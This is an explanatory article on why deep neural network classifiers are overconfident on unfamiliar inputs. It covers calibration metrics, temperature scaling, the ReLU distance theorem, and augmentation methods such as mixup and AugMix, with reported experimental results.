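# Data augmentation and trust scores as remedies for overconfident deep networks

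## What does it mean for a model to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs?

A deep neural network that sorts inputs into categories assigns a probability to each category, and people often treat the largest probability as the network's confidence in its answer. A network is overconfident when its confidence is higher, on average, than the share of its answers that are correct. The problem can be severe on inputs unlike the training data. For example, a network trained only on handwritten digits will still classify random noise as a digit, often with high confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network has low confidence. If the network reports high confidence regardless, the car has no signal to do so.

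A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and picks one of K classes that its designers fixed in advance. A deep classifier first computes K raw numbers, one for each class, which researchers call logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the logit for class k. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Confidence means the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicts, normally the largest softmax output, which is 0.844 in this example. Because the exponential function grows fast, a small rise in one logit can shift a lot of probability to that class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give this as a reason why softmax outputs on unfamiliar inputs are seldom spread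 evenly across the classes.

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data. It is called a shifted input if it still belongs to one of the known classes, as when a hospital buys a new scanner and the images look different but show the same diseases. An outlier belongs to none of the known classes, like a photograph of a shoe given to a digit classifier. Outliers can be near the training data or far from it. For the digit classifier, a handwritten letter is a near outlier and a square of random noise is a far one. The same distinctions apply to text. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained one classifier on 15 newsgroup topics and tested it on five others, which are near outliers. They also trained a part-of-speech tagger on Wall Street Journal articles and tested it on blog posts, where the words are still nouns and verbs but the style has shifted.

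### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

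Suppose a model makes 200 predictions. It gives 100 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 80 of these are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.6, and 55 are right, so the gap is 0.05. Each bin holds half of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. This model is overconfident in both bins, but the ECE would be the same if it were underconfident by the same amounts.

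*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) cites earlier work which found that ECE tends to understate miscalibration because it groups predictions into bins. Overconfidence on some inputs in a bin can cancel underconfidence on others. A low ECE also does not necessarily mean that the confidence is informative. A two-class model that reports 0.8 on every input and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong.

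The Brier score can differ between models that have the same accuracy and ECE. For each input, it takes the difference between the reported probability of each class and the truth (1 for the right class, 0 for the others), squares these differences and adds them up. The score is the average of these sums over all inputs, and lower is better. A model that reports 0.8 on every input and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.32. A second model might report 1.0 on half of the inputs and be right every time, and report 0.6 on the other half and be right 60% of the time. It has the same accuracy and ECE as the first, but its Brier score is 0.24.

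### Temperature scaling

The standard fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained model's logits by one number T before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 0.63 instead of 0.84. As T grows, confidence approaches 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

To choose the temperature T, one finds the value that gives the highest likelihood to the correct labels of held-out data, which the network did not train on. This problem is easy to solve, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that it has a single best solution if the network misclassifies at least one held-out example. If it misclassifies none, the best temperature is zero, which pushes every confidence to 1. A held-out set that is too small may contain no misclassified examples, so using it can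 make overconfidence worse.

Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so the predicted class never changes and neither does accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. With two classes, temperature scaling also preserves the ranking of different inputs by confidence. Confidence then depends only on the distance d between the two logits:

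confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

In a two-class model, the input with the larger gap d between its logits has the higher confidence at any temperature T. So if the model gives an outlier more confidence than a familiar input, it will still do so after temperature scaling. With three or more classes, the order can change. For example, at T = 1, an input with logits 1, 0 and −10 has a confidence of 0.73, and an input with logits 2, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.79. At T = 2, the confidences are 0.62 and 0.58, so the first input ranks higher.

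Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks of the time mostly had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10%, and that the error grew with depth and width. They pointed to the training objective, because a network that already classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly can reduce the loss further by raising its confidence. Temperature scaling works well on familiar data. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

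Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three newer image models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on familiar ImageNet photographs. Scaling helped here too, reducing ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. So it is no longer safe to assume that every deep network is overconfident on familiar data. But Hekler and colleagues also found that shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the designs they tested, old and new.

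A temperature fitted on familiar data doesn't account for a later shift in the inputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for geospatial data, measured an expected calibration error of 0.400 on cloud-corrupted images before temperature scaling and 0.403 after.

### Three tasks for one number

People want confidence to do several jobs on unfamiliar inputs, and success at one does not bring success at the others.

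A model should stay calibrated on shifted inputs, meaning that its average confidence should match its accuracy. If accuracy falls from 95% to 70% on scans from a new machine, average confidence should also fall to 70%. An average of 50% would be too low and would lead people to discard answers that are mostly right.

An outlier belongs to none of the classifier's classes, so every prediction for it is wrong and a perfectly calibrated confidence would be zero. A classifier with K classes cannot output that, because its K probabilities must add up to 1. The largest is therefore at least 1/K, which is 0.5 with two classes and 0.1 with ten. The best the classifier can do is spread its probability evenly. The practical task is detection, which means giving outliers lower scores than familiar inputs.

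Error detection means ranking predictions so that wrong ones get low scores, wherever the inputs came from. It can conflict with outlier detection. If a classifier correctly reads a scan from a new machine, an outlier detector may flag the scan because it is unfamiliar, while a good error detector would accept it because the prediction is correct.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) counted four research fields working on such problems, each with its own metrics and baselines. It also argued that in most applications it is unrealistic to expect failures only from shifts that change the label and not from shifts that preserve it. A method that does well in one field's tests may therefore be untested on the failures a hospital would mostly see.

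Both detection tasks use measures of ranking. The AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random familiar input above a random outlier or, in error detection, a random correct prediction above a random error. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The false positive rate at 95% true positives is the share of outliers that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. It can look much worse than the AUROC for the same model. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, on pictures of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.850, but 78% of the house numbers passed the threshold.

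Both measures depend only on the order of the probabilities, not on how high they are. To measure the level, Hein and colleagues report the mean maximum confidence, the average confidence over a set of inputs, which can be high on unfamiliar inputs even when the ranking is good. Their ordinarily trained digit classifier separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.998, yet its confidence on the noise averaged 0.463, and the minimum possible with ten classes is 0.1. The ranking succeeded because confidence on real digits averaged 0.991. On handwritten letters, which resemble digits much more than noise does, confidence averaged 0.821 and the AUROC fell to 0.883.

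Hendrycks and Gimpel found a wider gap in 2016. Their digit classifier's confidence separated digits from uniform noise with an AUROC of 99%, yet it averaged 83% on the noise. On ordinary test digits, confidence separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 97%, but still averaged 86% on the wrong ones.

Whether this matters depends on the use. Someone who can use examples of the expected outliers to set a threshold may need only the ranking. But the number itself must be right if a doctor reads "83%" on a screen, or if a program multiplies the probability by the loss from a mistake.

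### A test with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of each class for a real photograph, so it is hard to say how far a model's confidence should fall. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, avoided this problem by generating data from a formula. Each input was a point on a plane and belonged to one of two classes, which overlapped so much that even an ideal classifier would be right only about 74% of the time. They made two such datasets and trained models on samples of 250 to 10,000 points.

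They compared six algorithms, four of which use deep networks:

- an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks
- a variant of the ensemble that biases its members towards different classes
- Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off
- evidential deep learning, in which the network outputs a whole distribution over the class probabilities

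The other two algorithms, a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture model, are Bayesian methods that do not fix the number of parameters in advance. For every input, each algorithm gave a class probability and an uncertainty, measured as the standard deviation of that probability.

Elementary statistics suggests that an algorithm should report a class probability near 1/2 where it has little or no data. If we assume at the start that every possible frequency of a class is equally likely, and then observe N points, of which S belong to the class, the estimate is (S + 1)/(N + 2). This gives 1/2 with no observations and 2/3 after a single observation of the class. As N grows, the estimate approaches the plain frequency S/N. Grefsrud and colleagues point out that the estimate's bias towards 1/2 is desirable when data are scarce. They therefore judged calibration on familiar data separately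 from behaviour far from that data.

All six algorithms were fairly well calibrated on 10,000 test points from the same source as the training data. The researchers then tested them on 130 points 700 to 1,000 units from the centre, in five directions, whereas the sparse outskirts of the training data begin at about 20 or 30 units. On these far points, most of the deep-learning algorithms gave one class a probability of about 1, with an uncertainty of about 0. Evidential deep learning was a partial exception, with noisy probabilities around 0.9 on one dataset. The Gaussian process gave about 0.5 with high uncertainty, however much training data it had. The mixture model's uncertainty also stayed high, but its probabilities drifted from 0.5 towards 1 as the training data grew, and the researchers suspect numerical error. None of the deep-learning algorithms' uncertainties consistently reflected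 the lack of evidence.

Under the formula that generated the data, the class the networks favoured at those distances is almost certainly wrong in the first dataset and almost certainly right in the second. The networks assigned it a probability close to 1 in both, although no training points were nearby to justify that confidence.

Grefsrud and colleagues varied the network size, learning rate and other settings. Some combinations avoided this overconfidence and gave moderate probabilities far from the training data, but most of those networks had learned the task badly.

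The experiment is small, with two input features and simple networks, and the far points are very far from the data. It cannot establish how often a medical or driving system will meet such inputs. It does show that good calibration on familiar data does not automatically carry over to unfamiliar inputs, since it failed to do so even on a very easy problem. The result also agrees with a theorem of Hein and colleagues, which says that confidence in networks of this common type approaches 1 as an input moves farther from the data in almost any direction.

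One family of remedies adds synthetic, altered or unrelated inputs to the training data so that the network learns to assign lower confidence to its predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The other computes a trust score, separate from the model's own probability, to indicate whether a prediction should be trusted.

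## Why are deep networks confident far from their training data?

Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches 1 far from the training data in ReLU networks, which apply a function called the rectified linear unit (ReLU) between their layers. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The theorem covers extreme distances, so it does not establish why a network is overconfident on an ordinary photograph or patient record. Other researchers think a different cause matters more for such inputs.

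### How confidence grows with distance

Each hidden layer of a ReLU network computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and sets negative results to zero. Across all inputs that make the same units negative, each logit is a single affine function of the input, meaning a constant plus the sum of the input features, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Inputs that produce a different pattern of zeros get a different affine function.

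The network has a finite number of units, so it has finitely many such patterns. They divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and the logits are affine on each one. The regions are convex, so a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it. Convolutional layers, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling keep this structure, so the theorem covers many standard image classifiers.

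Now take an input x and multiply all its features by a growing number a. The point ax moves away from the origin along a ray. Once the ray leaves a region it cannot return, since the line between the two visits would have to stay inside the region. With only finitely many regions, the ray must at some point enter one that it never leaves. In that final region, the logit of class k is

a (v_k · x) + c_k

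where v_k holds the region's weights for class k and c_k is a constant. As a grows, the constants matter less and less. The class with the largest value of v_k · x pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows in proportion to a. The softmax turns this growing lead into a confidence that approaches 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits is 0.4a + 0.2. Confidence is then 0.65 at a = 1, 0.90 at a = 5 and 0.9997 at a = 20. Temperature scaling with T = 2 halves the gap, but confidence is still 0.98 at a = 20 and reaches 0.9997 by a = 40. Any fixed temperature only delays the rise. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the network's confidence on these inputs is high.

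The theorem has two exceptions. It does not hold in a region where two classes have identical weights, which Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine happening in a normally trained network. It also fails in directions where two classes tie for the largest v_k · x, but a random direction has zero probability of producing a tie. The proof does not use the training data, so collecting more data of the usual kind will not remove the effect.

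In 2018, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a network classified them with 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier, 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 28.1 for a network trained on house numbers. Even networks they had trained to report low confidence on noise reached 99.9%, although most needed a larger factor.

They contrast this with an older design, the radial basis function network, which compares the input with the training examples x_1 to x_N:

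f_k(x) = α_k1 exp(−γ‖x − x_1‖²) + … + α_kN exp(−γ‖x − x_N‖²)

Here f_k is the logit of class k, the α's are weights, and γ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K.

Hein and colleagues also calculate how far an input must be from the training data for the class probabilities to become nearly equal. Suppose there are ten classes, γ = 1, and the weights of any two classes differ by at most 20 in total. Every class probability is then within 0.01 of 0.1 once the nearest training example is 2.32 units away. So confidence far from the training data depends on whether the logits grow or fade with distance, and the softmax alone does not make it high. Some later deep networks are designed so that their confidence falls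 in a similar way.

### Bounded inputs and other designs

The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1. But limiting the range does not always prevent overconfidence. When Hein and colleagues capped the values in their magnified noise images at 1, ordinarily trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. These images are unusual, because multiplying noise by 8 and capping it puts about seven-eighths of the values at the maximum, but an overexposed camera might produce something similar.

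Medical records often have no such limits. A laboratory result in the wrong unit can be a thousand times too large while the rest of the record looks normal. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your Limits* that, under mild conditions, a ReLU classifier's uncertainty settles at a fixed level as a single feature grows more extreme.

Ulmer and Cinà's result also holds for ensembles and variational methods, which average the predictions of several sampled versions of a network. Each version's prediction settles, so the average does too. This is consistent with Grefsrud and colleagues' experiment, in which ensembles were overconfident.

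The theorem also requires the network to be affine on each region, so it does not cover the many newer networks that replace ReLU with smooth functions such as GELU and Swish. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) shows that these functions behave like ReLU for large inputs, so switching to them is unlikely to stop the logits from growing. Two older functions, tanh and the sigmoid, level off for large inputs, so the logits cannot grow without limit if the last hidden layer uses one of them.

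Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, takes the values of all the units in a layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If an input becomes ten times larger, the values in the first layer and their standard deviation both become roughly ten times larger, so the division cancels most of the increase.

Ziomek and colleagues proved that a single layer normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network trained to convergence keeps its expected output, averaged over random starting weights, bounded for every input. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. They saw the same pattern in small ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, whose outputs levelled off with layer normalisation but otherwise continued the trend at the edge of the training data in a straight line.

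These results concern regression, where the network predicts a number. In a classifier, bounded logits would keep confidence below 1, but not necessarily far below. If the gap between two logits levels off at 8, confidence levels off at 0.9997. Ziomek and colleagues also show that the bound depends on how training proceeds, because some networks with layer normalisation could fit the training data equally well with other weights that give unbounded outputs.

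### Why confidence often falls on unfamiliar images

Confidence detects outliers moderately well, so networks are not always as confident on outliers as on familiar inputs. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, report AUROCs of 75% to 99% for confidence across datasets and network designs. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 points.

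Their explanation starts with the last layer. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers, its features, which form a vector h. The last layer compares h with a weight vector w_k for each class. Leaving out constants, which tend to be small, the logit of class k is

‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k

where θ_k is the angle between the two vectors. Confidence is high if h is long and points in the direction of one class. Shortening h lowers confidence in the same way as raising the temperature, except that the amount can differ from input to input.

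Pearce and colleagues found that training tends to produce evenly spaced last-layer weight vectors of similar length. With three classes, the vectors are about 120 degrees apart, which leaves wide areas of low confidence between the classes. To test whether this matters, they fixed the last layer in worse arrangements and trained the rest of the network on three kinds of digit. Accuracy stayed above 99%, but the AUROC for separating digits from pictures of clothing fell from 98.6% to between 69.5% and 73.6%.

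Deep networks also act as filters, because training favours features that distinguish the known classes. A network trained on digits learns to detect strokes and loops, and a picture of a shirt contains few of these in the usual combinations. The shirt's feature vector therefore tends to be short or to point between the classes. In one set of examples, the vectors of six digits had lengths between 8.1 and 10.0, while those of four pieces of clothing had lengths between 1.3 and 3.9. Confidence on the clothing ranged from 0.56 to 0.99, so filtering lowered confidence much more for some items than for others.

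Pearce and colleagues also tested a digit classifier on about 100 million random black-and-white patterns, each 9 by 9 pixels. The patterns it classified most confidently looked like noisy digits.

This is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues because scaling up an image's pixel values lengthens its feature vector, while replacing the image with a picture of something else tends to shorten it. Pearce and colleagues argue that such scaling is a poor model of unfamiliar images, and they question whether a digit with brighter pixels even counts as an outlier. They also warn against drawing conclusions about image classifiers from examples with two input features, where a network has little to filter out. Their warning is a fair objection to applying the results of Grefsrud and colleagues to photographs, but not to small tables of measurements.

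*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) later found similar behaviour in image and text models across eight datasets. As inputs became less familiar, the models' predictions moved towards the best constant prediction, which is what a model should output if it has to ignore the input. For a classifier, this gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data.

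The researchers traced the drift to the later layers, whose weights respond strongly only to certain combinations of features. Unfamiliar inputs mostly produce other combinations, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants mostly determine the output.

With ten equally common classes, this drift takes confidence towards 0.1. The drift can be dangerous when some classes are more common than others. If 95% of the scans in a training set are healthy, the best constant prediction is "healthy" with a probability of 0.95, so a network could drift towards a confident and possibly wrong answer. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to the drift, including adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool a network. They do not yet know in general when the drift occurs or how far it goes.

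They suggest using the drift by training a model to predict the reward for each action, including declining to answer. In their example with ten classes, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and declining earns 0. The average reward for naming any class is −3.5, so a model that drifts towards the averages will decline. On four image datasets, such models declined more often as the inputs became less familiar.

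### Extrapolation or overlapping features

Softmax confidence still misses many outliers, and Pearce and colleagues tried to measure why. One cause is extrapolation, where an outlier's features lie away from those of the training data but in an area where softmax confidence is high. Hein and colleagues describe this kind of failure. Another cause is feature overlap, where an outlier has nearly the same final features as a familiar input. For example, a network trained on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, classified handwritten digits as boots with high confidence because it had not kept the information that distinguishes a digit from a boot.

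To separate extrapolation from overlap, they fitted a density model to the final features of the training data. The model gives low scores to features in areas with little training data, even where softmax confidence is high. They attributed the density score's improvement over softmax confidence to extrapolation, and the remaining shortfall from a perfect AUROC to overlap. The networks were ResNet18 image classifiers, each trained on one of five datasets and tested on the other four.

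| Training data | AUROC points lost to extrapolation | AUROC points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Extrapolation mattered more for the simple grey images and overlap for the colour photographs. The figures are rough. The extrapolation column includes losses from familiar inputs that are ambiguous and rightly get low confidence. The researchers also chose the density model's settings by its AUROC on this task, which probably makes extrapolation look more important than it is. But a density model that fits the features badly will miss some outliers whose features are distinct, and the method counts these as overlap. The experiment also doesn't show whether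 the probabilities are too high.

Which remedy works better depends on the cause. If the problem is extrapolation, the input is still unusual in the final features, so a trust score based on distance or density in feature space can detect it. Adding unfamiliar inputs to the training data can also lower confidence near those inputs, but in a ReLU network it will not stop confidence from rising again much farther away.

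If the problem is overlap, a trust score that uses only the final features cannot help, because those features don't distinguish the outlier from the familiar input. The score would have to use earlier layers or the input itself, or the network would have to learn more informative features. Outlier training might produce such features, because training a network to give low confidence to digits and high confidence to boots favors features that tell them apart.

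Pre-training on a large and varied dataset might also reduce overlap. Pearce and colleagues took a network pre-trained on ImageNet and adapted it separately to satellite images, cancer tissue, pets, flowers and beans, using the other four datasets as outliers each time. The density score's average AUROC rounded to 100.0%, which left almost no overlap, and the best softmax score averaged 99.7%. Pre-training may explain only part of this result, because the network design and datasets also differed from those in the first experiment, and some of the new datasets, such as cancer tissue and pets, look very little alike.

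## Does training on blended or altered examples make confidence more reliable?

Data augmentation adds altered or synthetic inputs to the training data. Researchers designed most of the common methods to raise accuracy, and changes in confidence were a side effect. Some methods alter an image but keep its label, so a rotated image of a cat is still labeled a cat with probability 1. Others also soften the label by splitting its probability between several classes. Soft labels tend to lower confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This often improves calibration on shifted inputs, but it can make outliers harder to detect.

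### Mixup and soft labels

Mixup blends two randomly chosen training examples, including their labels:

x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

Here x_i and x_j are the inputs, y_i and y_j are their labels written as lists of class probabilities, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.7, the first image shows a cat, and the second shows a dog. A pixel with brightness 0.8 in the cat image and 0.3 in the dog image has brightness 0.65 in the blend. The blend's label is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog.

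Each blend gets a new weight λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around 0.5. A larger α makes the blending stronger. With α = 0.2, about two-thirds of the blends take more than 90% of their content from one image. With α = 1, all weights are equally likely, so only a fifth of the blends are that lopsided. With α = 10, about 93% of the blends take between 30% and 70% from each image.

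Soft labels hold confidence down when a network is trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss. Each training step pushes the logit of class k in proportion to y_k − p_k, where y_k is the label's probability for that class and p_k is the network's. With a hard label, the push on the correct class is 1 − p_k. This never reaches zero, so the network can always reduce its loss by becoming more confident. With a target of 0.7, the push reverses once the network's probability exceeds 0.7. In a two-class network, the loss on the cat-dog blend is lowest when the gap between the logits is 0.85. A gap of 4, which gives a confidence of 0.98, would raise the loss from 0.61 to 1.22.

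Label smoothing has a similar effect without blending any images. It spreads a small share of each label's probability, typically 0.1, equally across all the classes. With ten classes, the target becomes 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others.

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, tested whether mixup improves calibration. They trained several network designs on image datasets that ranged from small pictures of clothing to ImageNet, and found that mixup generally reduced the ECE. It also helped on three text datasets, where they blended the numerical representations of the words. Their results for a network called ResNet-18 show how much depends on α:

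| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 0.023 | 78.3% | 0.049 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.2% | 0.019 | 79.6% | 0.035 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0% | 0.100 | 79.5% | 0.091 |

Moderate blending improved calibration slightly. Stronger blending left accuracy almost unchanged but made the network underconfident, with a much higher ECE than ordinary training produced.

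To test whether the blended images or the soft labels caused the improvement, the researchers blended images as before but gave each blend the hard label of the nearer class. This did not bring the same benefit, which suggests that soft labels are necessary. The researchers also trained some networks for 1,000 passes through the data, and the calibration of the mixup networks did not deteriorate.

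Thulasidasan and colleagues then tested unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and showed it photographs from unseen ImageNet classes as well as random noise. Mixup raised the AUROC from 80.6% to 83.3% on the photographs and from 73.3% to 95.9% on the noise. Temperature scaling reduced it to 56.2% and 54.2%. The researchers say this happened because scaling lowered confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images alike. But lower confidence alone would not change an AUROC, so scaling must also have changed how the images ranked by confidence, which is possible with ten classes.

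They also moved STL-10 images step by step in random directions, away from the training data. The ordinary network's confidence fell at first and then rose again, while the mixup network's confidence and accuracy both declined gradually. This is encouraging, but blends always lie between training images, so mixup does not directly constrain confidence far outside them. The theorem of Hein and colleagues still applies to a mixup-trained ReLU network, so its confidence should eventually rise again.

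### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, proposed a method that makes varied versions of a single image and keeps its label hard. It works in three steps:

1. Build three chains of one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing the number of colour levels.
2. Apply each chain to the original image and average the three results, using random weights that add up to 1.
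3. Blend this average with the original image, using another random weight.

Long chains of operations can distort an image beyond recognition. Blending the results with the original keeps it recognisable while still producing a lot of variety.

For each training image, AugMix makes two such versions and adds a consistency loss that penalises the network for giving different predictions for the three images. Let p_0 be the prediction for the original, p_1 and p_2 the predictions for the altered versions, and M the average of the three. The penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

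JS = [KL(p_0‖M) + KL(p_1‖M) + KL(p_2‖M)] / 3

KL(p‖M), the sum of p_k ln(p_k / M_k) over all classes, measures how far p is from M. If there are two classes and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.8 and 0.4 for the altered versions, the average M gives "cat" 0.7 and the penalty is about 0.11. The penalty would be zero if all three predictions agreed. The network can reduce it by recognising the altered cats better or by becoming less confident about the original.

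Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. They left operations that resemble these corruptions out of training, so the corruptions were new to the network. They measured calibration with the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. It gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does. The table gives averages over four network designs.

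| Training | Wrong answers, clean images | RMS calibration error, clean | Wrong answers, corrupted images | RMS calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4% | 5.7% | 29.0% | 23.0% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 13.9% | 23.5% | 11.4% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 3.6% | 12.5% | 8.5% |

AugMix had the lowest calibration error on both clean and corrupted images. It also cut the share of wrong answers on corrupted images by more than half, so part of the improvement in calibration probably comes from accuracy rising towards confidence. Higher accuracy is useful for shifted inputs, but it doesn't help with outliers.

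The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered for accuracy. For one network, random chains of operations alone reduced the error rate on corrupted images from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding the consistency loss lowered it to 14.7%, and the full method, which also includes blending, lowered it to 11.2%.

On clean images, mixup had a much higher calibration error than ordinary training, contrary to what Thulasidasan and colleagues found with moderate blending. Strong blending is a likely reason. On corrupted images, mixup had about half the calibration error of ordinary training. A network that is underconfident on familiar images can become better calibrated as the images become more corrupted, because its accuracy drops towards its confidence. Good calibration at one level of corruption therefore doesn't show that the network adjusts its confidence by the right amount.

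### Does the benefit survive temperature scaling?

If mixup's main effect is to lower confidence on all inputs, temperature scaling might achieve the same thing after training. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods with and without temperature scaling on three sets of artificially corrupted images and three sets with real shifts: Camelyon17 (tissue slides from other hospitals), iWildCam (wildlife photographs from other camera traps) and FMoW (satellite images from other regions). Each cell shows the ECE before and after temperature scaling, in per cent.

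| Shifted test images | Ordinary training | Mixup | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 23.5 → 17.2 | 14.8 → 17.8 | 11.0 → 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 41.2 → 13.3 | 12.4 → 16.3 | 16.1 → 7.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 25.8 → 36.2 | 11.8 → 16.8 | 22.6 → 12.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 12.2 → 6.2 | 2.6 → 2.1 | 17.0 → 8.2 |
| iWildCam | 15.0 → 3.6 | 3.5 → 3.9 | 22.2 → 3.4 |
| FMoW | 41.9 → 5.7 | 25.2 → 5.5 | 48.7 → 3.1 |

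Before temperature scaling, networks trained with mixup were better calibrated than ordinarily trained ones on all six datasets. After scaling, they were clearly better on only two, Tiny-ImageNet-C and Camelyon17. On the three corrupted datasets, scaling made the mixup networks' calibration worse. One possible explanation is that these networks were underconfident on the familiar images used to choose the temperature. The best temperature would then be below 1, which raises confidence on every input, including corrupted images where it is already too high.

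After temperature scaling, AugMix was better calibrated than ordinary training on five of the six datasets, but its accuracy was poor on several of them. On Camelyon17, its accuracy was 71%, compared with 87% for ordinary training. On FMoW, it was 27%, compared with 52%, which shows that a model can have a low ECE and still be wrong most of the time. AugMix's operations may remove details that matter in tissue slides and satellite images. Zhang and colleagues' version may also have been poorly suited to these tasks, since it reduced accuracy even on Tiny-ImageNet-C, which has the kind of corruptions AugMix was supposed to help with.

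### Combining augmentation with ensembles

Averaging lowers an ensemble's confidence where its networks disagree. If three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the ensemble's confidence is 0.7. This helps when the individual networks are overconfident, but it can make the ensemble underconfident when they are not.

In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) trained three types of ensemble with mixup on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Mixup raised accuracy but worsened calibration on familiar images for all three. Single networks trained with mixup were already underconfident, and the ensembles were more so. Label smoothing caused the same problem, particularly when the researchers moved 0.2 or more of each label's probability to other classes. AugMix on its own, which uses hard labels, did not make ensembles underconfident.

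Mixup ensembles stayed well calibrated on corrupted images. Wen and colleagues explain that networks become more overconfident as corruption increases, so a tendency towards underconfidence does less harm on these images. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, adding mixup to an AugMix ensemble raised the ECE on familiar images from 3.0% to 4.2% but lowered it on corrupted images from 7.1% to 4.8%.

Their correction, CAMixup, applies mixup only to classes on which the model is overconfident. After each pass through the training data, it compares average confidence with accuracy for every class on 2,500 held-out images. If confidence is lower than accuracy for a class, that class gets no mixup in the next pass. In one ensemble, cats and dogs received mixup in more than 80% of passes, while cars and ships, which are easier to recognise, received it in fewer than 10%.

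CAMixup reduced the ECE of one type of ensemble on familiar images to less than a fifth of its value with ordinary mixup, and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. In the CIFAR-100 experiment with AugMix, CAMixup reduced the ECE to 2.4% on familiar images and 4.4% on corrupted ones, so the benefit persisted under shift. On ImageNet, the ECE fell by less, from 2.1% with mixup to 1.5%.

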